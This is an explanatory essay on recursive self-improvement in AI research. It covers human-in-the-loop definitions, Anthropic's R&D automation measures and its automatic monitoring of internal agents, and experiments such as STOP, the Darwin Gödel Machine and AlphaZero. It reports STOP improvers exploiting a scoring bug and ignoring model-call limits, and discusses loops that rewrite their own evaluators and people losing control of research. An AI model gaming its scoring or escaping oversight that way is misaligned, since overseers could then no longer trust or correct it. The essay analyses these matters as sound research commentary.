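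The counts come from a sample of published papers, sorted by keyword rules that one person corrected, and companies keep much of their most advanced work secret. The shortage of closed loops in the papers is therefore weak evidence about what Anthropic or OpenAI do internally.

Burtsev uses "closure" to mean the share of a gain that reaches the next system. It is a property of the development process, "not simply of model autonomy". Closure can be high even with many people involved, if they judge AI contributions efficiently and put them to use. A highly autonomous process can have low closure if its results fail evaluation, can't run safely or never reach the next model.

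People can still reduce closure by being slow. Imagine that a laboratory's reviewers can check 100 proposed changes a week. If its AI produces 80 good ones, they can all go into the next model, but if a better AI produces 1,000, only 100 can. The laboratory makes slightly more progress, but it uses only a tenth of what its AI offers. Anthropic has already run into human code review as a bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Removing the reviewers would help only if an automatic check could sort good changes from bad ones about as well. Otherwise bad changes would go into the next model too.

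### Why human absence might matter

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told TechCrunch that companies using AI for as much of their research as they can aren't yet doing recursive self-improvement. In the classic definition, she said, "there are no humans needed". She compared the present with the history of programming. Programmers moved from machine code to assembly language and then to compiled languages, and each step took them further from the workings of the computer, but a person was still in charge.

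The label "classic" is not quite accurate, since neither Good nor Yudkowsky required the absence of people. Her distinction is still useful because it leaves another term for the ordinary case. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, which reports on an expert workshop from July 2025, defines "AI R&D automation" (automation of research and development) as any use of AI that speeds up progress in AI. Under these definitions, a laboratory can have a great deal of AI R&D automation without any recursive self-improvement.

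Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, makes a similar division in Hyperdimensional. Under weak recursion, a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron and stronger alloys, and railways carried the equipment and materials for building more railways. Ball considers this pattern both normal and among the most powerful in the history of technology. Under strong recursion, a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own. As far as he knows, this has never happened. Even humans don't qualify, because each generation leaves the next more knowledge but doesn't design better brains for its children.

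Ball draws the line there because he thinks it would be a bad idea to let AI run the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight. He supports laws to prevent that, but he doesn't want them to cover weak recursion, which also helps with safety research. He reads METR's findings about Anthropic as good evidence of weak recursion and almost no evidence of strong recursion.

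There is also an argument from speed. Suppose people do a tenth of the work in each round of development and can't be hurried. Even if AI does the rest instantly, a round still takes a tenth as long as it used to, and no further improvement in AI can shorten it. If people do only a hundredth of the work, the limit is a hundredfold speed-up. So the limit recedes as people do less, and it disappears only when they do nothing. (Training time and the supply of chips would still set limits of their own.)

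Ball's weak category is too broad. It includes both an Iron Age smithy and a laboratory where AI does 99% of the research and a handful of people approve the plans. A better alloy made better tools, but smiths still had to think of the next alloy themselves, whereas the laboratory's AI does most of that work. Ball himself says that weak recursion could bring faster progress in AI over the next year or so than ever before, and could make the best systems considerably more dangerous. His division is based on who is in charge, so someone who hears that recursion is "only weak" could easily assume, wrongly, that progress will be slow.

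### Why it might not

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, has described progress towards recursive self-improvement as "a continuum". He added, according to TechCrunch, that what people usually mean by the term would bring "a next level of acceleration", and that the industry isn't quite there yet. He doesn't mention how many people would still be involved. On a continuum, nothing special has to happen when the last person leaves the process, and what matters is how fast the models improve.

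A loop with people in it can compound. Suppose a hundred researchers make every decision at a laboratory. Each new model makes them 20% more productive than the last, while each improvement takes 10% more work to find than the one before. Every round then takes 1.1/1.2, or about 92%, of the time of the previous round. After ten rounds, a round takes about 42% as long as it did at the start, with the same hundred people still making every decision. If some of their work stays at human speed, the rounds can't keep getting shorter forever, but they can get much shorter before they reach that limit.

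METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* likewise objects that the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not account for the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Someone who watches only for humans to leave the loop would also miss this acceleration.

The human-absence test is a poor guide to when progress speeds up. It is a better guide to when people lose control of the research, but it can still detect that late, because people can lose control while they are nominally in charge.

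### How few humans is none?

The phrase "no humans needed" is also imprecise. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, distinguishes three milestones in a post for the blog Planned Obsolescence, and the phrase could describe an AI system at any of them. She defines each milestone by what would happen to output if the people disappeared.

At any point in the history of farming, removing all the people would have cut output by 100%, because tractors and harvesters don't run farms on their own. Removing the machines today would probably cut yields by well over 90%. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other.

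The same test works for a research team. Suppose a team and its AI agents together make 100 improvements to a model each year. This figure and those below are invented, but each row fits Cotra's definitions.

| Stage | Team and agents together | Team alone | Agents alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| Adequacy | 100 | 60 | 5 |
| Parity | 100 | 30 | 35 |
| Supremacy | 100 | 10 | 105 |

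Adequacy is the point at which the agents can make any progress at all by themselves. At that point they repeat each other's experiments and spend months on dead ends, but they still find five improvements a year. Removing the people slows progress by 95%.

At parity, removing the agents reduces output by 70 improvements, while removing the people reduces it by 65. The loss from removing people is still large because they may still be much better than the agents at some of the work, such as choosing which experiments to run.

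At supremacy, removing the people increases output. The agents now find 105 improvements because they no longer wait for anyone to read their reports. Cotra's example is chess, where a human working with a top program can avoid losing to another program only by playing every move their own program recommends.

She had earlier defined "full automation" of AI research as the point at which a leading company could fire its whole technical staff and see its progress slow by less than 25%. She calls the 25% figure arbitrary and places the threshold somewhat beyond parity. In the example, the agents alone would have to make more than 75 improvements a year to meet it.

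A laboratory that removed its researchers from the loop at adequacy would nearly stop its own progress. No company would do that, and Cotra points out that this makes adequacy hard to detect. A company gains by dismissing its researchers only at supremacy. Until then, keeping people in the loop produces better models, so commercial interest and caution both favor keeping them. After that, keeping them slows progress, and a company might have to resist competitive pressure to dismiss them.

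Definitions of recursive self-improvement rarely specify which milestone they refer to. Toner's phrase could fit all three, depending on what the humans aren't needed for. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes AI that improves itself with "little to no help from humans", which would allow a few people to remain. Anthropic defines it by what an AI system can do, so a company could have such a system and still keep people in charge of it.

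Cotra suspects that agents left alone today would get catastrophically stuck and that research would halt within weeks. But she wouldn't be shocked if they had already reached adequacy, and she expects it within a couple of years. She thinks parity could take another couple of years, and supremacy less than a year after that, because parity would be like having millions of researchers instead of thousands. The last step is the most doubtful, since it assumes there would be enough chips for the extra researchers' experiments.

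### How much AI does by itself

Nobody can run Cotra's test on a real laboratory, so researchers mostly measure individual tasks. Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) lists more than sixty tasks involved in making a frontier model, from monitoring training runs to deciding which results to scale up, and rates each from 0 to 5.

| Level | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Gives occasional help that doesn't change how people work |
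| 2 | Assists: speeds up parts of the task while a person drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates: does large chunks under close human direction |
| 4 | Leads: does most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Works autonomously, with little or no human involvement |

Anthropic adopted this scale for its R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, so people were still closely directing roughly two-thirds of it. None was at level 5, which, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, requires an AI system to identify a problem, work out what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution without human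 involvement.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* notes that the company's own models made the ratings. The ratings drew on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Epoch AI describes its own ratings as "quite subjective". Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check such figures.

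A constant bias in Claude's favour would inflate both figures but leave the rise visible. The size of the rise is harder to interpret, because the levels are discrete steps. If many tasks were just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved many of them up to it by August. The increase from under 1% to 26% therefore doesn't mean that Claude became 26 times as useful.

The index also doesn't measure closure. A project that Claude led from start to finish counts as AI-led even if it turned out to be a dead end. The share at level 4 could in theory rise to 100% even if a person supervised every task.

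*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that don't require anyone to rate tasks, such as how researchers spend their time and what share of research spending goes to capital rather than labour. If AI were replacing researchers, spending should shift from salaries to chips. But it would also shift if a company kept the same staff and ran bigger experiments, so the spending measure needs to be used alongside others.

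### Six days without a supervisor

Task ratings don't measure whether AI can take on a whole research question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's central question but not the paper itself. It had six days, $3,000 in model credit, additional compute credit, and web access. The papers' original authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

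The reviewers rejected both of the agent's papers. One got 2 out of 6 overall and the other got 1, and both reviewers were confident in their judgement. The agent had done all the engineering without human help, and its first ideas were close to those of the original authors. But it tested them on small datasets it put together by hand or generated, then presented the weak negative results as findings. In both runs, it dropped its most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. It also finished with more than half its budget unspent.

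The agent could get a fair assessment of its work, but it was especially poor at responding to criticism. The AI reviewers it used to assess its drafts raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, and they never recommended acceptance over dozens of revisions. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffolding and got similar results, which makes it less likely that the original results were due to a single model or badly chosen scaffolding. But two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Stronger models have since come out, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

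The rejections are compatible with Claude leading 26% of Anthropic's work. A task in the index can be a well-defined piece of a project that someone else chose, whereas the NeurIPS test required the agent to decide what evidence would settle the question and when to start again. Kirgis and colleagues note that agents have beaten human experts at narrower research tasks that a program can score, such as making a small model train faster. Chen and colleagues similarly found across the literature that systems improve themselves most where their success can be strongly checked.

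Autonomy therefore seems to have come first where results are easy to check. The two NeurIPS runs had high autonomy but almost no closure, because the work would have been of little use to the researchers who had asked the question.

### What counts as being in the loop

An AI laboratory might have no human researchers but still depend on people to set its goals, supply its computing power or approve its training runs. Whether those people are in the loop depends on how much their decisions affect the next round of improvement.

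Someone who sets a system the goal "build a better version of yourself" and then leaves has started the loop but isn't in it. Someone who decides after each round which weaknesses to work on is still doing research, even if AI writes all the code and runs all the experiments. A goal that people set once can also keep its influence through the tests that define success, but that influence fades if the system may rewrite those tests. Chen and colleagues call a closed loop that changes its own evaluator open-ended self-improvement. They consider it the most consequential kind of self-improvement and found very few examples.

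If the people who build data centres count as being in the loop, removing humans requires robots that can mine ore, make chips and repair power stations. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate when AI might reach that point. Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. A definition that counts suppliers could therefore date recursive self-improvement decades later than one that counts only researchers, even though the research would progress at the same speed.

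Cotra also imagines an AI population that relies on human workers who wear head cameras and take instructions from the AI through earpieces. Lee thinks this would take tens of millions of people, and hopes they wouldn't put up with it. The AI would fail without these workers, but they would have no say in what it built next. Investors and power companies are in a stronger position today because, although they don't steer the research, they can slow it down by refusing to provide more money or electricity.

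Approval is the hardest case, because it can involve a great deal of human scrutiny or almost none. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint reports that an automatic monitor checked all of their actions before they took effect, and blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions that Anthropic analysed. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of the most serious to people. Staff also see the results of the agents they use themselves, but at this scale, people oversee the agents mainly by deciding what the automatic systems should look for.

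Suppose a manager approves each training run after reading a summary that an AI system wrote. She helps determine what the next model will be if she understands the plans, has time to question them, and sometimes rejects one. But if she has approved the last two hundred runs unchanged because she can't judge them, the research would go the same way without her.

Cotra's test measures only how much output would fall if the people left, so it misses their power to stop the loop. Someone who only holds a veto adds nothing to output and may reduce it, but she could be the only person able to halt a run when something goes wrong.

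## Compilers and programs that edit themselves

Software that works on itself is much older than language models. A compiler translates the source code that people write into instructions that a chip runs. Many compilers are self-hosting, which means they are written in the language they translate and can translate their own source code into a new copy of themselves. A compiler that produces faster programs can therefore also produce a faster copy of itself. Programmers have used this loop for decades, and it has never led to runaway improvement.

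### One compiler, built three times

The GNU Compiler Collection (GCC), a free compiler, goes through the loop whenever someone builds it on an ordinary machine with the default settings. GCC's *Makefile Targets* calls this a three-stage bootstrap. Suppose programmers have just written a new optimiser, the part of a compiler meant to speed up programs, and it makes compiled programs run 20% faster.

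1. The old compiler compiles the new source code. The result, stage 1, contains the new optimiser, so the programs it produces are fast. But stage 1 itself came out of the old compiler, so it still runs at the old speed.
2. Stage 1 compiles the same source code. The result, stage 2, also contains the new optimiser, and this time the new optimiser has worked on the compiler too. Stage 2 produces fast programs and runs 20% faster.
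3. Stage 2 compiles the same source code again. The result, stage 3, is identical to stage 2.

Nothing changes in the last step because stages 1 and 2 follow the same instructions, though at different speeds, and so produce the same output from the same source code. GCC's developers use this as a test. OSDev Wiki's *Building GCC* explains that the third build serves only to check the compiler and triples the build time. If stages 2 and 3 differ, according to GCC's build guide, stage 2 has probably compiled the source code wrongly, and someone should investigate.

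So a loop can have high closure and no compounding. The compiler gets the whole 20% gain, which makes it faster but no better at finding optimisations. Only the programmers can change that, by writing a better optimiser.

GCC also has a build option that uses measurements of the compiler to make it faster. The build first produces a version that counts how often each part of the compiler runs, then uses that version to compile the compiler, and finally uses the counts to optimize the finished compiler. In experiments with an old version, GCC 3.3, this made compiling C programs about 7% faster. Repeating the process should add little, because the compiler still does the same work and the counts will be about the same.

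Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Recursion Magic* describes a kind of compiler that would gain more than once from optimising itself. It has too many possible optimisations to try, so it searches until its time runs out. If it becomes 20% faster, it can search further in the same time and find more. On the assumption that 20% more searching finds 20% more improvement, the total gain rises to 24% in the second round and 24.8% in the third, and approaches 25% after that. (This is the feedback sum with a g of 0.2.) Yudkowsky called the assumption unrealistic, but the example shows that a program can get better at improving itself and still level off.

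One reader of the post objected that people use computers to build better computers and editors to write better editors, much as Dean Ball's smiths used iron to make more iron, so the self that improves is the whole system of people and machines. Another replied that editors don't help much with writing better editors. A moderately good one is enough for the job, and better ideas about what an editor should do are harder to find. Counting people as part of the self includes the source of those ideas, but it doesn't make the tools contribute more to them.

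### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat's 1980s program EURISKO could change its own heuristics, or rules of thumb. Some heuristics proposed new ones and could also be applied to themselves. For instance, EURISKO derived "investigate cases close to extremes" from "investigate extreme cases". Yudkowsky reports that it became champion at Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships, without having played a human before. Lenat also applied it to computer chip design.

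In 2008, Yudkowsky thought EURISKO might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built. Its loop was tighter than the compiler's because it could change the rules it used to look for improvements. But it stalled because its improvements led to too few further improvements, even after Lenat helped it prune its rules.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that EURISKO's changes were either blind or came from simple procedures, and neither finds good ideas quickly among so many possible ones. In his view, it lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of the bad options. Lenat apparently drew a different lesson. According to one participant in a 1998 mailing-list exchange, *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Lenat thought that researchers had already found most of the big gains and that further progress depended on collecting many small pieces of knowledge.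 Lenat then spent years on Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense in this way. The other participant replied that Lenat must have been wrong, because Cyc had failed at its main goals.

A failed follow-up is weak evidence about why the first program stalled, and the first program's success is uncertain. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) reports that nobody was known to have confirmed Lenat's results, or even seriously tried, and raises the possibility that EURISKO was a case of Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its owner's reactions. The question is fair because Lenat helped prune the rules, so some of the insight could have been his.

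Both explanations suggest that a language model should do better than EURISKO did. It has learned an enormous number of small pieces of knowledge from its training text, and the changes it proposes to a program are far from random.

### Language models that rewrite their scaffolding

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) had a program use GPT-4 to revise its own code. They started with an improver, a short program that takes a piece of code, prompts the language model for several better versions, scores them, and returns the best one. Since the improver is also code, they could run it on its own code.

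To do so, they needed a score for improvers. They gave an improver a set of practice tasks, had it improve a starting solution to each one, and took the average score of the results. In their notation, û is that average, L is the language model and I is the improver. Each round is then

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L).

In each round, the improver uses the language model to revise its own code to try to do better on the practice tasks. The next round uses the new version.

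The practice task was to predict the correct labels for new ten-bit strings. Each label depends on whether certain hidden positions in the string contain an odd number of ones, and some of the labels the program is given are wrong. The first improver scored 61%, and the average over five runs rose during the first three rounds. Zelikman and colleagues then took one of the better improvers, after four rounds, and tested it on five tasks that had not been used to develop it.

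| New task | First improver | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring distances between grids of text | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying a logical formula (3-SAT) | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Splitting a network in two (maxcut) | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| The bit puzzle without wrong labels | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The gains vary a lot, and picking a good improver makes them look larger than they would with an average one. But the improver had learned something general about searching for better code. GPT-4 proposed well-known search methods, such as keeping a list of the best attempts and building on each, or accepting some worse versions early on to avoid getting stuck.

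The results depended on the model. With GPT-3.5, average performance fell over the rounds, and only 12% of runs improved by at least 3%. GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable ideas but implemented them badly, and any repairs then had to be made by the damaged improver itself. Even with GPT-4, an improver that did better on the practice tasks wasn't necessarily better at editing improvers, so performance could fall within a run.

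The program also had to be kept from exploiting the scoring. In one case, a mistake in the scoring code let a solution reach an "accuracy" of over 1000% by returning its answers in an unexpected format. When Zelikman and colleagues didn't enforce the limits on how often an improver could call the model, versions that ignored the limits scored better and were selected. A loop that keeps whatever scores highest will keep these tricks along with real improvements.

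Zelikman and colleagues wrote that their system "is not full recursive self-improvement", because GPT-4 itself never changed. The improver can write better prompts and make better use of the responses, but it can't get an idea from GPT-4 that GPT-4 is unable to produce.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP kept a single improver and replaced it every round, so one bad edit could spoil the rounds that followed. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) kept all the working versions instead. The name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for a reasonably complex AI, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes a change and tests whether it helped.

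It starts with one coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. Each round has four steps.

1. The system picks a parent from its archive of agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but any agent can be chosen.
2. The parent looks at the records of its own attempts at a coding test and proposes a feature that would have helped.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
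4. The new agent takes the coding test. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20.0% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had added finer tools for viewing and editing files, and a procedure for making several attempts at a task and asking a model to choose the best one.

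The best evidence that better agents made better changes comes from a comparison run in which the original agent made all the changes, however good its offspring became. Scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off, and the final agents were worse than those of the full system. Keeping an archive of earlier versions also helped. A system that kept only the latest version did worse, and the line that led to the best SWE-bench agent twice passed through a version that scored lower than its parent.

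The finished scaffolding also helped a different model. Zhang and colleagues had run the SWE-bench experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the finished scaffolding, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% in the original scaffolding.

A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and was expensive, and Zhang and colleagues left open whether a longer run would have kept improving. They expected the fixed language model to be the limit, and later results fit this. Anthropic reports that models' SWE-bench scores rose from low single digits to close to the maximum in two years. Developers also improved the scaffolding in that period, and some models had probably seen the problems in training, but replacing the model still seems to have raised scores more than 80 rounds of editing the scaffolding did.

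### Does the ability to improve also improve?

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a single score both to measure how well an agent codes and to estimate how well it will edit itself. This is reasonable for coding agents, because editing their own program is a coding task. It does not work for other skills, since getting better at writing poetry, for example, does not make an agent better at rewriting its own program.

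*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine. It guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, so an agent with a mediocre score can still be worth building on. Another successor, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), went further and tried to isolate the ability to improve and measure it.

In the original system, people wrote the procedure that turns an agent's test results into an instruction about what to fix, and the agent could not change it. A hyperagent puts that procedure into the same editable program as everything else, so the agent can rewrite both how it does its tasks and how it improves itself. Among other things, the hyperagents gave themselves a lasting memory and a way to track which changes had worked.

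On new test tasks, the best hyperagents scored 0.710 at predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper and 0.372 at designing rewards for training a simulated robot. When the researchers froze the part that makes the changes, the scores were 0.0 and 0.213. The original Darwin Gödel Machine scored 0.0 on both tasks. After the researchers adapted its instructions to the new tasks by hand, it scored 0.590 and 0.348, which was not significantly different from the hyperagents' scores. The hyperagents had therefore adapted themselves to the tasks about as well as people had adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine.

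Zhang and colleagues tested whether a hyperagent had become better at improving agents by trying it on a new task, grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. They froze the improver, the part that makes changes, let it produce up to 50 new grading agents, and measured how far the best one surpassed the starting agent. The original improver produced no gain in the typical run, and improvers from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine produced almost none. Improvers from the hyperagent runs produced a large gain, and a further test showed that nearly all of it came from the improvers rather than from the agents transferred with them.

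This is good evidence that the ability to improve can itself improve and that some of the improvement carries over to other subjects. The size of the gain is harder to interpret, because the starting agent scored zero by giving answers in the wrong format. An improver that had learned to check the format would gain a lot from that alone.

A system can also become better at improving without its gains compounding. The compiler with a time limit did, and it stopped at 25%. A test for compounding would have to measure whether the gains shrink over successive generations of improvers, each made by the last. Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement", and mention that the language model, the tasks and the scoring were all fixed.

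### A faster kernel and a slightly faster Gemini

None of these programs changed its underlying model. But Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has done so indirectly, by speeding up the training of the Gemini models it runs on.

AlphaEvolve uses evolutionary search to improve programs. A person gives it a description of the problem, a working initial program, and an evaluator that scores programs. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system picks earlier programs from a database and asks language models to modify them. It then compiles and scores the results, and returns only the best correct ones to the database. It also keeps a variety of programs so the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

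In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had made an important kernel in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. A kernel is a small program that repeatedly carries out one operation on a chip, in this case multiplying large tables of numbers.

The two figures are consistent because the kernel accounts for only part of the training time. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19% less time. If that saves 1% of the total, the kernel must have taken about 5% of the training time. Even if AlphaEvolve had made it instantaneous, training would have been only about 5% shorter.

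Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the speedup of a whole process when one part of it gets faster. If that part takes up a share f of the original time and becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times as fast.

| Share of the time the part takes | Whole process if the part is 3 times as fast | Whole process if the part is 52 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
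| 5% | 1.03 times as fast | 1.05 times as fast |
| 50% | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 2.5 times | 8.5 times |

For a part that takes 5% of the time, the difference between a good speed-up and a spectacular one hardly matters.

A 1% saving does feed back into AlphaEvolve, since a later Gemini can run a later version of it, but the gain in ability is very small. Cunningham and colleagues used a rate of about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each doubling of training compute. At that rate, using the 1% for more training would raise the next Gemini's score by less than a tenth of a point.

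Small savings can still add up, since about 70 separate savings of 1% would halve the training time. A system that searches continuously could find many that engineers would never have time to look for. Whether it does depends on how many parts of the training process have a good automatic test, and on how much faster those parts can still be made.

People also remain more involved than the word "evolve" suggests. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics. They spent many months discovering constraints they had failed to specify and adjusting their goals until the system produced valid solutions. Optimizing a kernel is easier because people already know what a correct result looks like and can time the code.

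### From 3 times to 52 times as fast

A test run by Anthropic looks like much stronger evidence. With each model release, the company gives the new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

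Anthropic warns in a footnote that the 52-fold result shouldn't be read as a real-world training speed-up, because it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Code that a person can make 4 times as fast in an afternoon leaves plenty. Expert engineers have already worked on the code that trains a frontier model, so it presumably leaves much less. Amdahl's law then limits how much any remaining speed-up would shorten the whole process.

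The figures also don't measure feedback, because each model starts from the same code. Mythos Preview wasn't building on what Opus 4 had done. The rise from 3 to 52 shows that Claude became much better at one kind of improvement, but it reflects everything that made Claude better during that year, including more chips and the work of Anthropic's researchers. Finding out how much this skill contributed to the next Claude would require a different measurement.

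### Auto-Research and the problem of scale

TechCrunch reports that Andrej Karpathy's Auto-Research, whose agents experiment on a small model, has mostly produced minor improvements. Karpathy wrote in March 2026, "It's not novel, ground-breaking 'research' (yet)".

Karpathy now works on the first stage of training at Anthropic, where he could apply the method to a full-scale model. The startup Adaption hopes its similar tool, AutoScientist, will make frontier models easier to train. But a change that improves a small model may not improve a large one.

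Anthropic ran into this difficulty in another experiment, in which a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety: how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, but the agents designed all the experiments. The method they found didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic actually uses, so much of the gain didn't reach the system doing the improving.

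### What each loop leaves fixed

In each of these cases, some part of the loop stays fixed however well the rest works. That part is usually a better predictor of what happens next than the size of the latest gain.

| Case | Compounding | Closure | Autonomy | Fixed part that limits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC bootstrap | None | High for speed, none for skill at optimising | The build runs by itself, but people write the source code | The optimiser's logic |
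| EURISKO | Faded out | High | Partial, since Lenat helped prune the rules | Its methods of finding ideas, or its stock of knowledge |
| STOP | Gains over a few rounds | High for the scaffolding, none for the weights | High during a run | GPT-4 and the scoring |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Better agents made better changes, but nobody has shown acceleration | High for the scaffolding, none for the weights | High during a run | The language model, the benchmark and the rules for choosing parents |
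| Hyperagents | The improver improved, but nobody has shown acceleration | Higher, since the agents could also edit how they improve | High during a run | The language model, the tasks and the scoring |
| AlphaEvolve's kernel | Very small | Real but weak, through the next Gemini | The search runs by itself, but people set the problem | The other 95% of training time |
| Anthropic's training-code task | Not measured | None within the test | High within the task | The starting code and the goal |
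| Auto-Research | None shown | Low | High | The model that runs the agents |

Chen and colleagues would count all the recent examples as "bounded self-refinement", because each system works towards a standard that it can't change. They expect such processes to converge. But a fixed standard doesn't have to mean slow progress. A system judged on training cost, for example, could keep lowering that cost for a long time without changing the goal.

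Yudkowsky expected self-improvement to either flatline or explode. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, he thought the chance of anything resembling human-scale progress was "unbelievably low". The compiler and EURISKO did flatline. STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine can't show whether he was right, because their most important part, the language model, was never used to improve itself. Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2025 that a future version of the Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite its training script and update the language model too. They left this out because training such a model takes so much computing power.

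## Self-play and training on a model's own data

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote the program around its model, but not the model itself. Self-play instead changes the weights of a system's neural network. The system plays against itself, or sets itself problems, and learns from the results. The best-known example is AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind built in 2017. It started with only the rules of chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and became better than any human at all three.

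### How AlphaZero improves

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. Given a position, the network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. The search uses these estimates to look ahead through the promising moves, the likely replies, and the moves that follow. The move it selects is usually better than the network's first guess.

Training uses the difference between the two.

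1. AlphaZero plays games against itself, and the search chooses every move.
2. The rules determine who won.
3. The learning algorithm adjusts the network so that its quick estimates come closer to the search's choices and to the actual results.
4. The search now starts from better guesses and wastes less time on bad moves, so it finds better moves, which the network can learn from in turn.

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes AlphaZero's training as repeatedly distilling the results of the search back into the network that guides it. Closure is high, because the network that helps produce the better moves also learns from them. But the learning algorithm, the search procedure, the kind and size of network, and the rules of the game never change.

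An invented example shows how its strength levels off. Suppose the network alone finds the best move in 50% of positions, and search raises that to 70%. After training, the network reaches 70% by itself. If search then reaches 80%, and 85% after the next round, the gains are 20, 10 and 5 points. If they keep halving, the total approaches 90%, which is the feedback sum with g = 0.5. The gains shrink because looking ahead helps least in the remaining positions, and because a network of fixed size can store only so much of what the search finds. The game also sets an upper limit, which is perfect play.

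More search time or a bigger network would raise the level AlphaZero reaches, but people have to supply them. Even with fixed parts, AlphaZero got far beyond the best human players before it levelled off, so a damped loop can reach a superhuman level in its own subject.

### Generate, filter, train, repeat

No rules determine whether a language model has won when it writes an essay or a proof, so the score has to come from something else. STaR, a 2022 method by Eric Zelikman and others, used problems with known answers. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the model writes out its reasoning for each problem and trains on the attempts that reach the correct answer, and then the process repeats.

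Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten. Filtering its attempts against an answer key leaves only those with the right answer to train on. The key adds information that the model's unfiltered output lacked.

However, the filter can only keep what the model produces. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts on average, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of including a success. If it solves the problem once in a million attempts, the chance is about 0.01%. So the method mostly makes the model reliable at things it could already do occasionally. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites earlier work that calls this "sharpening".

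Sharpening can still extend the range of problems a model can solve. A model that gets each step of a five-step problem right half the time solves the whole problem in 3% of attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it solves the problem in 59% of attempts. It then starts to produce some correct solutions to harder problems that it almost never solved before, and the next round can train on those.

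Filtering by final answer also keeps solutions that reach the right answer by luck, despite bad reasoning. Later methods therefore try to score the individual steps, which takes more resources.

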